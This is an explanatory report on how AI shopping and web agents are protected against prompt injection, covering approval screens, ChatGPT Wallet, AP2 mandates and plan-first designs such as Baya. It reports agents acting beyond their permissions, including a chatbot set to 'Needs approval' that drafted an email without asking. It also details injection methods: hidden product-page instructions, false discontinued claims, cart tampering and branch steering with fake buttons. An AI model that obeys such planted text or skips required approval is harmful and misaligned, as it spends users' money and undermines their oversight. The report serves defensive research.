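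The team tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged six legitimate and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
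| The same facts, organised around the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the outcome may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The new layout made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of these with either layout.

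In real use, the outcome request could lead people to refuse many more legitimate actions for each extra unsafe one they stop, because attacks are much rarer than in the study. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would refuse about 58 more legitimate actions per 1,000 requests with the outcome request than with the short description, and stop about 0.3 more unsafe ones. People who rarely met an attack would probably refuse less often, but they might also miss more attacks.

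The researchers tested the monitor separately, without people. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When it blocked everything it flagged or couldn't assess, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks.

Those results assume that the monitor has a record of every relevant event. With incomplete records, it detected 64 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86 percent. A browser's records would often be incomplete. For example, they may show only that the agent downloaded a spreadsheet from an accounting site, not how the site produced it. If the monitor misses a connection, the approval request shown to the user will omit it too. Hossain and colleagues have not tested whether people notice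 when the stated consequence is wrong.

### How often an agent should ask

Both designs improve a request once the agent has decided to make one. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) models when a user should check an agent's work. Frequent checks take time, but the agent has to redo more steps when an error is caught late.

For a task of $N$ steps, the model uses these quantities:

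- $p_k$ is the probability that the agent performs step $k$ correctly.
- $c_j$ is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step $j$.
- $d_k$ is the time needed to inspect step $k$ when looking for an error.
- $f_m$ is the time needed to tell the agent how to correct step $m$.
- $r_k$ is the time the agent needs to redo step $k$.

If the user last verified step $i$ and next checks at step $j$, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

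$$T(i,j) = c_j + P_{ij}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that every step since the last check is correct, the product of those steps' $p_k$. $Q_{im}$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first wrong one. $V(j)$ is the expected time from step $j$ onwards with the best choice of later checks, and $V(N) = 0$. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total expected time.

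This example uses invented numbers for a two-step errand. The agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes $r$ seconds. The example excludes correction time because the user has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

Let $M$ be the expected time for one step with its own check. If the step is wrong, the user inspects it, the agent redoes it and the user checks again:

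$$M = 10 + 0.1(5 + r + M)$$

Checking after both steps takes $2M$. With a single check at the end, an error in the first step means redoing both, so the expected time $E$ is

$$E = 10 + 0.1(5 + 2r + E) + 0.09(10 + r + M)$$

The single check is better if redoing a step takes 20 seconds, at 20.5 seconds against 27.8 for two checks, but two checks are better if redoing a step takes 200 seconds, at 67.8 seconds against 80.5. The second check becomes worth the extra interruption when redoing a step takes about 86 seconds.

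Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 with one check at the end. Most people (39) preferred the model's checks. Almost all the benefit came from errors early in a task, where the extra checks reduced the time by about 29 percent, while for late errors they increased it by 4.5 percent. All the errors were ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock.

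### When an attacker causes the error

The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. But a user can't undo a completed payment or the theft of a login code. Setting $r$ extremely high doesn't solve this, because the model places its checks after steps, so the user would confirm a payment right after the money had gone. The check has to come before such actions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

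An agent's success on honest pages is also a poor guide to what it will do on a hostile one. Yet the paper proposes raising $p_k$ as the agent succeeds, which leads to fewer checks. In the errand with a 200-second redo, raising the agent's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent makes a single final check the better choice again, at 16.4 seconds against 24.3.

An attacker who knows the schedule can choose an action that nobody will check. *Audit Games* (2013) models this as a contest between a defender who can inspect only one of several targets and an adversary who picks the best target in response. The defender may do best by inspecting at random, with chosen probabilities. Suppose an attacker could steal $100 by one route or $300 by another, and an inspection always stops the theft. If the user always inspected the second route, the attacker would take the $100. If the user randomly inspected the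 second route 75% of the time and the first route 25% of the time, either route would yield $75 on average.

*Audit Games* also includes punishment for an adversary who gets caught. Someone who leaves a malicious comment on a public page has little to lose, so occasional inspections would probably deter few web attackers. And since confirming a $300 payment takes ten seconds, a user has no reason to skip the check a quarter of the time.

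Finally, the model assumes that a user who checks will recognise an error. In the team's preliminary study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though nobody was trying to hide it. The model is therefore useful for spacing out reviews of work that the agent can redo, such as filling a cart, but not for deciding whether to ask before paying.

### What an approval request should contain

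The three proposals ask for different kinds of attention:

| Design | What the user has to do | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Action Card | Check the facts and any warning before each irreversible action | No |
| Consequence-oriented approval | State restrictions at the start, then compare each proposed outcome with them | Yes, 80 people, with simulated attacks |
| Confirmation-frequency model | Review the work at scheduled points and find the first error | Yes, 48 people, without attacks |

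The card requires the least effort from users when the action is routine. Consequence-oriented approval requires more reading, and people in that study rated its workload well above that of the short description. It also depends on users knowing in advance what they want to forbid.

A good request would combine the two designs. It would show the exact action, the recipient, the amount and the data that would leave the account, all taken from the browser or the service. It would also quote the user's instruction and show where each important detail came from. If an agent is paying a plumber's bill, for example, the request might show the payee's full name and account number, and that the number came from an email that arrived today. A user who has paid this plumber before would then have a reason to compare it with the old number. If the software can't establish one of these facts, the request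 should mark it as unconfirmed.

People may approve an action they should refuse even when the request describes it accurately. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many actions that went beyond the task. Because people may not read even a well-designed request carefully, checks by the service remain valuable, since they don't depend on anyone reading it.

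The agent also has to ask reliably. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that most either asked often or relied on automated review that users could barely see or control. With the setting "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. A well-designed approval card would not have helped in either case, because the user would never have seen it.

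## ChatGPT Wallet: letting an agent shop while the user approves payment

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay with a user's card after the user approves the purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At launch, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US-issued card could use it.

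### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks a dot to buy a dehumidifier for a damp basement. The errand is invented, but the payment steps follow the accounts by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*:

1. The user adds a card to Wallet, which they do only once.
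2. The dot reads shops' pages, picks a model and fills a cart.
3. Wallet shows the user the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, and the charge lands on the real card.
6. Wallet keeps a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.

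Because the dot never has the real card number, a page can't trick it into typing that number into a form, as Wu and colleagues' course selection page was designed to do. The approval is also hard to skip because the dot gets the token only after the check. If it were persuaded not to ask for approval, it couldn't pay.

These protections cover only payments that go through Wallet. Many shops store a customer's card, and an agent signed in to one of them may be able to order without a token. Zenity's attack on Atlas ended with an order charged to the card in the victim's Amazon account. OpenAI designs dots to ask before any payment, but for a stored card that safeguard may depend on the model following its instructions.

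### What the approval screen can't reveal

In the dehumidifier errand, a shop's page could mislead the dot at several points before the user sees anything. OpenAI says the user reviews the items, the total and the card. The screen may show other details, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as part of the review.

| What a page could influence | Part of the described review? | What the user could still miss |
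|---|---|---|
| Which products the dot compared | No | A cheaper model that the dot rejected |
| The chosen item | Yes | A false claim that led the dot to choose it |
| The price | Yes, in the total | A lower price elsewhere |
| The seller | Not mentioned | A shop that never sends the goods |
| Returns and renewals | Not mentioned | A subscription, or a sale with no refunds |
| The delivery address | Not mentioned | An address that belongs to the attacker |

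The last three are fairly easy to fix, because a screen can show a seller's name and an address. OpenAI should include the address if it doesn't already, since Zenity's attack worked by changing it.

The first two are harder. Suppose the shop sells a suitable dehumidifier for $180, but its page falsely lists that model as discontinued and replaced by a $260 one. The dot puts the $260 model in the cart. Every detail on the approval screen is then accurate, and a user who doesn't know what dehumidifiers cost has no reason to refuse. The approval request described by Hossain and colleagues would help only if the purchase broke a restriction the user had stated, such as a budget.

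Shops can also limit the choice by refusing agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin. Fraud filters may also decline legitimate purchases. A dot may therefore recommend whichever seller accepts it, and the user would see only the recommendation.

### What a signed mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published design for recording what a user authorised in signed records called mandates. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the items in a particular cart, and the Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

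When the user is present, the merchant first signs the finished cart, $x$. The agent then passes the proposed mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. The screen shows the user the content, gets a check such as a fingerprint, and signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the cart, a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart. If $h_C$ is the code in the Checkout Mandate and $h_P$ the code in the Payment Mandate, the purchase is valid only if

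$$h_C = h_P = h(x)$$

If a merchant raised the price after the user signed, $h(x)$ would change and the check would fail. The payment processor must also verify that the payment credential belongs to this checkout.

As with the Verifiable Action Card, the model doesn't control what the trusted surface displays. But the merchant writes and signs the cart, so even a screen that shows the cart accurately can repeat whatever the merchant chose to say about the product.

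AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* doesn't claim that the protocol prevents this. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They ran their attacks on a testbed they built, because no complete public deployment existed. They concluded that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs.

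### A false fact and a valid cart

Two teams have tested how easily a merchant's text can exploit this gap. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta asked an AP2 shopping agent for basketball shoes ten times with an instruction hidden in a product description. The agent ranked the attacker's product first every time, and never did so in ten runs without the instruction. In six of the ten runs with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

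Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study in September. They used AP2's own sample software and tried three kinds of attack:

- Text told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90 percent of 50 scenarios.
- Text told the agent to alter the cart, for instance by adding an item. This worked in 56 percent of 50.
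- Text made a false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued. The agent recommended the dearer one in 73 percent of 90.

The tests used small, cheap Gemini models. The team refined the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and their success rates rose from 32 to 90 percent and from 14 to 56 percent. The higher rates therefore apply to an attacker who has had time to practise.

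The lookup attack is another case of the confused deputy. The agent had permission to request payment methods and could identify any customer by email address, so a product page could supply the address. Louck and colleagues removed the address from the request. In their version, the wallet identifies the customer from the login session and returns a token that only one merchant can redeem, for one cart. This is close to Hardy's remedy, and it blocked the attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. Google accepted their report of the attack as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on a fix when they wrote the paper.

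Checks that compared the signed cart with the products and prices the shop had displayed caught the altered carts. They rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from false information, because in each one the agent had ordered a real product at its displayed price.

Larger models did not reliably resist the false claim. Across 17 Google models, the agent recommended the more expensive product between 23 and 73 percent of the time, and two of the larger Pro models exceeded 60 percent. The rate was 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was only 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 because that model tended to check availability with the merchant or suggest a third product, so models can evidently learn to verify such claims.

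The team also pasted the claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, which rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the strongest version of the claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials on the same page without the claim. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance. It suggests that the filter checked what the user typed but not what the assistant fetched.

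There appears to be no published security test of ChatGPT Wallet. The AP2 results don't give a rate for dots, because dots run on newer models and a different payment system. The results are still relevant to Wallet's approval screen because there, too, a false claim about a product leaves the items and the total accurate.

### Approving limits instead of a cart

OpenAI intends to ask users for approval less often. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company's expectation that users will "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would approve such purchases in advance, so a dot working overnight could buy something before the price went up, without waiting for a fingerprint.

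AP2 already describes how this could work. The user signs "open" mandates that contain constraints $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers, and then leaves. The agent later assembles a cart and signs the final mandates with its own key. The companies that verify them accept the purchase only if

$$c_1(x) \land c_2(x) \land \cdots \land c_n(x)$$

is true, meaning that the purchase satisfies every constraint. If a merchant can't tell whether it does, the merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

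As in Hossen's authority envelope, software outside the model makes the comparison, so misleading text on a page can't sway it. But an empty envelope permits nothing, while an empty list of AP2 constraints permits any cart, because there is no condition for the cart to break. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves the list empty. The user's approval of the cart is then the only safeguard against a bad choice. The sample agent for absent users does set a list of sellers and a price limit.

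To find out what those two limits would catch, the team applied them to the results of attacks on 27 models:

| What the false claim led to | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account the attacker chose | 634 | The list of sellers rejected all of them |
| A price of $401.35 instead of the displayed $349 | 534 | A limit at the requested price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The price limit accepted all of them |
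| A dearer product | 567 | A tight price limit rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

A $200 limit would block the $260 dehumidifier, but a $300 limit would allow it. In general, if a suitable product costs $p$ and the limit is $B$, a misled agent can overspend by up to $B - p$ on genuine goods, and the user can lose all of $B$ if nothing arrives. A tight limit protects better, but to set one the user has to know roughly what the product should cost, which may be what they wanted the agent to find out.

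A limit on each purchase also does little to control total spending if the agent can keep buying. Four purchases a week under a $100 limit could cost $400. The user also needs a limit on total spending for the period, and AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for several carts at once. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, merchants and payment companies presumably have to enforce that rule.

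Louck and colleagues propose a compromise for users who set no budget, in which the software asks for confirmation whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts that had got past the other checks. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases in which the user wanted the more expensive product and had stated no budget, but none of the eight in which the user had stated one.

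The team says that stating a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too generous, because their rule doesn't require confirmation for a more expensive product within the budget. With a $300 budget, the user would not be asked to confirm the $180 dehumidifier. The rule also doesn't require confirmation if the attacker's product is the cheapest one, as a worthless imitation might well be.

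### Who pays when the purchase was a mistake

Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. For US credit cards, those protections start with Regulation Z, a federal rule that limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The rule also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, generally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

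Those rules deal well with some of the ways a dot's purchase could go wrong. If a thief used the card number, the charge would be unauthorised. If the shop took $180 and sent nothing, the user could dispute the charge even though they had approved it.

The $260 dehumidifier is a weaker case because the user approved the item and the price, and the shop delivered what the cart listed. The user might argue that the shop lied about the cheaper model, but they would have to discover the lie first. Otherwise they depend on the shop's policy, since Wallet leaves returns to the shop.

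The law is least clear when a manipulated agent buys something the user never saw. Under Regulation Z, card use is unauthorised if it is by a person other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. Suppose a dot with advance approval for household goods buys a dehumidifier and has it sent to an attacker. The user can say they authorised purchases for their own home and got no benefit from this one. The card issuer can reply that the user gave the dot authority to shop, that the purchase was within the limits, and that the merchant could not have known about the manipulation. The definition also refers to a "person", which a dot is not. The regulation was written for people who lend or lose their cards, and its text does not settle the matter.

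Debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts come under a different rule, Regulation E, which may protect the user less. If a consumer gives someone a card or another means of access and that person takes more than the consumer allowed, the transfer generally counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that the same applies to an agent with access to the account. The user could answer that the payment was actually made by the attacker, whom they never gave access.

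Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund an unauthorised one by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. These rules could help a user whose agent bought something outside the agreed limits. But the directive also allows consent to a series of payments, so a bank could treat approval in advance as consent to everything within the limits.

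Signed mandates would give both sides better evidence, but they would help the merchant more. AP2's introduction says that agents create "ambiguity around transaction liability". The protocol lets the parties combine mandates and receipts to show what each of them saw and signed, but it leaves others to resolve disputes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, describes the Checkout Mandate as proof that "protects business". A merchant can use it to show that the user approved the $260 model. The mandate doesn't contain the false sentence that led the dot to choose that model, so a misled user would need a separate record of the pages the dot read.

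### Payments that nobody can take back

A buyer can dispute a card payment because the card issuer stands between the buyer and the seller. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it can reverse the charge and recover the money from the merchant's bank. The buyer may lose the dispute, but can still try to get the money back for weeks after the purchase.

A bank transfer that the user sends is much harder to recover. The bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may have already moved it, and banks often treat the transfer as authorised even if someone tricked the sender. OpenAI leaves transfers to the user, so a person has to send these hard-to-reverse payments, though a misled agent could still supply the wrong account number.

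Cryptocurrency payments usually can't be reversed. Once the network confirms a transfer, only the recipient can send the money back, which a thief won't do. This makes cryptocurrency attractive to anyone trying to steal through an agent, and Zscaler has already found a fake cryptocurrency service built to mislead AI models.

A signed mandate doesn't change any of this. AP2 works with any payment method, including those that send money directly to the merchant, so the same valid mandate could accompany a card charge that the issuer can reverse or a transfer that nobody can. An agent's spending limit should therefore depend on how it pays. If the limit is $200 a month, the most a user could lose by card is $200, and they might recover some of it, but they should assume that any cryptocurrency sent to the wrong person is gone.

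## Agents that fix their plan before they read untrusted content

A spending limit caps how much money a misled agent can lose, but the agent still chooses its next action after reading a stranger's text. Some researchers instead want software to fix the agent's steps before the agent opens a page. Nothing on the page can then add a step, so a user can delegate the task without trusting every page involved. Hossen's authority envelope did this for a single access grant, and other designs try to do it for a whole task.

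### Separating the plan from the data

The best-known early design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) describes it as an important advance because it doesn't rely on AI models to police themselves. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a program of the steps to take. The other has no tools. It reads emails and other untrusted content, and extracts what the program needs, such as a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks how it uses each piece of data. This is like applying Meta's Rule of Two inside a single agent, since the model that plans the actions never reads untrusted content.

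CaMeL works with tools whose effects are known in advance, such as a function that sends an email. A web agent mostly clicks, and the effect of a click depends on the page. A planner without access to the page can't distinguish a click that buys a product from one that deletes an account.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that web agents should plan first, and that websites need better interfaces to make this possible. Most current agents are reactive: they read the latest page and then pick an action, so an attacker's words reach the model just as it is deciding what to do. A clean list of website functions doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent summarising reviews could read an instruction in one of them and call the function that adds a product to the cart. The website would receive a valid request. To rule this out, the agent has to commit to its program before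 it reads the reviews.

### Buying headphones with Baya

Many of the same researchers, at UC Berkeley, then built such an agent, called Baya. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, give the example of a user who wants the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in their cart. Baya would handle the request like this:

1. Before any user arrives, the researchers write a Trusted Website API for the shop. This is a list of functions with their inputs, outputs, side effects and possible errors. The search function, for example, returns each product's name, price, rating and stock status, and changes nothing on the site.
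2. Baya compiles the request. A coding agent with no access to the network reads the request and the list of functions, writes a Python program, and tests it on invented responses.
3. A separate process runs the program on the live shop. The program searches for headphones, drops those that cost too much, sorts the rest by rating and adds the top one to the cart.
4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives a restricted error message and can rewrite the program, up to three times. The message can say that the shop requires a quantity, but it can't include a review or a product description.

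In effect, the program computes

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in L,\ \text{price}(p) < 200} \text{rating}(p)$$

where $L$ is the list of products that the search returns, and then adds $p^*$ to the cart. A seller can still influence the result, for instance by collecting false five-star ratings. But a review that tells the agent to forget the budget and buy a $2,000 pair has no effect, because the program never reads reviews. Nor can anything on the page make Baya place the order, since the program has no step for that.

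Some tasks require a model to interpret text, such as finding the reviewers who complain that a product's ear cups are too small. The program can pass the reviews to a language model that has no tools and returns only a value. In the team's tests, only 11 of 627 programs called a model this way.

### What Baya achieves and what it costs

The team tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and on 84 prompt injection attacks. They used three language models in each test and compared Baya with two reactive agents.

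| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that diverted the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 s |
| Reactive, with browser and API | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| Reactive, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 s |

An attack "diverted" an agent if it led the agent to take any action towards the attacker's goal. Even without Baya, attackers rarely reached that goal. They succeeded in only one of the 12 tested combinations of reactive agent, model and site, and in that one only 5.6 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore can't show how much damage Baya would prevent. Baya's design is stronger evidence than its benchmark score, because injected text never reaches the model that writes the program.

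Baya also completed more tasks, which is more surprising because security restrictions usually make an agent less useful. The website functions explain part of the gain, since they also helped the reactive agent. Writing a whole program at once probably explains much of the rest. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, the reactive agent with the same functions did better on both shopping sites. Reordering an item takes one click on "Reorder" in a browser, while a program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, supply shipping and billing details, and submit the order.

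Baya takes more than five minutes per task on average, nearly four times as long as the reactive agent with the same functions, though it could save time on repeated errands by reusing programs. The table's figures also leave out the work of building the Trusted Website APIs, which the researchers wrote by hand for four sites. Real websites rarely offer anything as complete. The forum software in WebArena, for example, has only 16 built-in functions, enough for a third of the forum tasks. A user therefore couldn't send Baya to a shop's website unless someone had already built a suitable API for it.

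Baya's guarantee also requires the website's operator and the model's provider to be honest and the API code to be correct. AI could write that code more cheaply by exploring each site, but it might encounter a prompt injection there. Piet and colleagues warn that a poisoned function for fetching reviews could also send data to an attacker in every later task that used it.

### Protecting actions and protecting judgments

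Baya prevents what the researchers call control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker makes the agent take a step that the program doesn't contain. An attacker may still influence the agent's judgments and so change the result of a step that the program does contain, which the researchers call outcome manipulation.

If the recipe blog and the grocer had suitable functions, a program could use a model to extract the ingredients, then add each one to the cart. The page might still cause the program to add 500 grams of salt, but it couldn't change the delivery address, because no step in the program does that.

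Manipulating a model's judgment can do serious harm if that judgment controls an important step. Piet and colleagues mention a program that approves a software change if a model judges the code to be valid. An attacker who fools the model can get the change approved without altering the program.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence that hides the parts of a page that strangers wrote. The agent can ask a second model about the hidden text, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. This keeps injected instructions from reaching the agent, but the answer can still be false. In later tests reported in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), injected instructions never succeeded against this defence, while false data succeeded in 43 to 63 percent of trials,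 depending on the model. The tests included only six false-data scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the small number of scenarios doesn't explain such a large difference.

It helps to have the second model read each review separately, as Nikolić and colleagues do. A malicious review can then distort only its own score. Among 100 reviews rated from one to five stars, it could shift the average by at most

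$$\frac{5 - 1}{100} = 0.04$$

stars, so an attacker would need many reviews to change the outcome. This doesn't help when the agent is looking for one particular item, because a single false "yes" can make it act on the wrong one.

Baya doesn't try to protect against false reviews that contain no hidden instructions, because Piet and colleagues reason that such reviews would mislead a person too. That is a fair limit for a security guarantee, but the user still ends up with the wrong headphones. The guarantee also doesn't cover the shop that falsely listed its $180 dehumidifier as discontinued, because Baya assumes that the site's operator is honest.

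A fixed plan can still give an attacker a choice of actions if it contains branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from what is on the screen, and describes an attack called branch steering. If the plan has a branch that depends on whether a certain button appears, an attacker can add a fake button to lead the agent down a valid but dangerous branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a system that limits the sites and tools available in each branch. If the user's request lacks a value that matters for security, such as a payee's account number, and no approved source can supply it, the system asks the user while it is still writing the plan, before any hostile page has had a chance to influence the question.

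### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Piet and colleagues went through 860 WebArena tasks by hand to see how many an agent could plan before reading any content. They judged that ordinary code could handle 81 percent. The other 19 percent needed a model to interpret text, but the agent could still fix the steps in advance. They found no task that required the agent to take its instructions from a page.

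These percentages are based on the assumption that every website has a complete API, and they come from a benchmark of clear, self-contained tasks. People also ask agents to read their email and do whatever it requires. Baya can't support that request, because the emails determine the steps. Such tasks surely make up some share of real use, especially for assistants like dots that look for work on their own.

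A compiled program also handles small surprises badly. If the user types "furnture", it may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while a reactive agent would probably notice the mistake and search again. Piet and colleagues suggest that a program that gets stuck should report the problem to the user, who can clarify the request. Or, with the user's permission, it could switch to a reactive mode with fewer powers, such as read-only access. They still prefer reactive agents for websites that change often, open-ended exploration, and tasks that span many sites.

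### Prismata: limiting what a reactive agent can click

Prismata (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each page but restricts what it can do there, so nobody has to prepare the site first. The paper gives the example of a user who wants a bow tie from a shop where an attacker has posted a review telling agents to reset the user's password. Ordering a bow tie never requires the account settings, so Prismata disables the settings button before the agent receives the page.

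A language model has to decide which buttons the task needs, and the attacker may try to mislead that model too. For each button, Prismata therefore gives the model only the user's task, the button and the page elements that enclose it. This prevents a review elsewhere on the page from affecting the decision.

This would fail if a stranger's text enclosed the button. Prismata therefore also works down the tree from the top. When it reaches a sign such as the heading "Reviews", it treats everything below as untrusted without reading it. It then removes that content, or makes it read-only if the task requires it. Villa and colleagues checked 5,664 real pages to see how often both protections would fail. Of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content, 1.2 percent enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and 0.1 percent did so without an earlier sign. Language models did most of the labelling,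 so the percentages are approximate.

The main test used three kinds of malicious pop-up, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent's model:

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in which the agent interacted with the pop-up | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The loss of 3.3 percentage points when there was no attack is small, although this agent failed most tasks anyway. Model costs rose by almost half. Pop-ups are also a fairly easy target, because hardly any task needs them and Prismata can remove them. An instruction inside a review that the agent has to read would be a harder test. On a benchmark that places attacks in users' posts, only one of 42 attacks worked even without Prismata, so blocking that one is little evidence that Prismata protects against such attacks.

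Prismata's protection is less certain than Baya's because it depends on models labelling the page correctly. On 20 sample pages, an expert would have withheld about 1.3 percent of the elements that the most cautious model let through. Neither Prismata nor Baya is designed to stop false reviews from swaying a choice.

### How often a secure agent has to ask

Many secure agents ask a person for approval whenever they can't establish that an action is safe. An agent that asks constantly is nominally secure but saves its user little work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while remaining secure.

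They measure it in two ways. Let $n$ be the number of tasks, $D$ the set of tasks that the agent completes, and $v_i$ the number of approvals it needs in task $i$. Then

$$\text{approval load} = \sum_{i \in D} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in D : v_i \le k\}|}{n}$$

TCR@$k$ is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals, so TCR@0 covers those it completes without asking at all. The team, mostly at Microsoft, compared four agents on AgentDojo. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

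| Agent | Approval load | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only if untrusted data may have influenced the action | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the security rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

This comparison assumes that a person refuses every attack, so all four agents are equally secure. The gains come entirely from not asking for approval when it is unnecessary. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent against 75.7 percent).

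Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an endorsement covers everything in the email, so if an attacker has slipped in an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, Prudentia can carry it out without asking again.

The assumption of a perfect approver is optimistic, given how many unsafe actions people approved in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Both models are also old now. The security rules only establish that untrusted text didn't influence an action. They don't prevent an agent from misunderstanding its user and ordering the wrong food, so a person still has things to check even when few actions require approval.

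### Fewer questions through better tracking

An agent needs fewer approvals if its software knows exactly which text the agent has read. A simplified count for one task is

$$A = \sum_{t} c_t u_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ could change something in the user's account, and $u_t$ is 1 if the agent has read untrusted text by then. Suppose a user asks for a particular pair of headphones, and the product page also contains reviews. If the software can label only whole pages, the agent has read untrusted text as soon as it opens this one. It then has to ask before it adds the headphones to the cart, before it goes to the checkout and before it orders, so $A = 3$. If the software can label each part of the page, it can hide the reviews, and $A = 0$. If the user wants the agent to choose by reading reviews, all three questions return.

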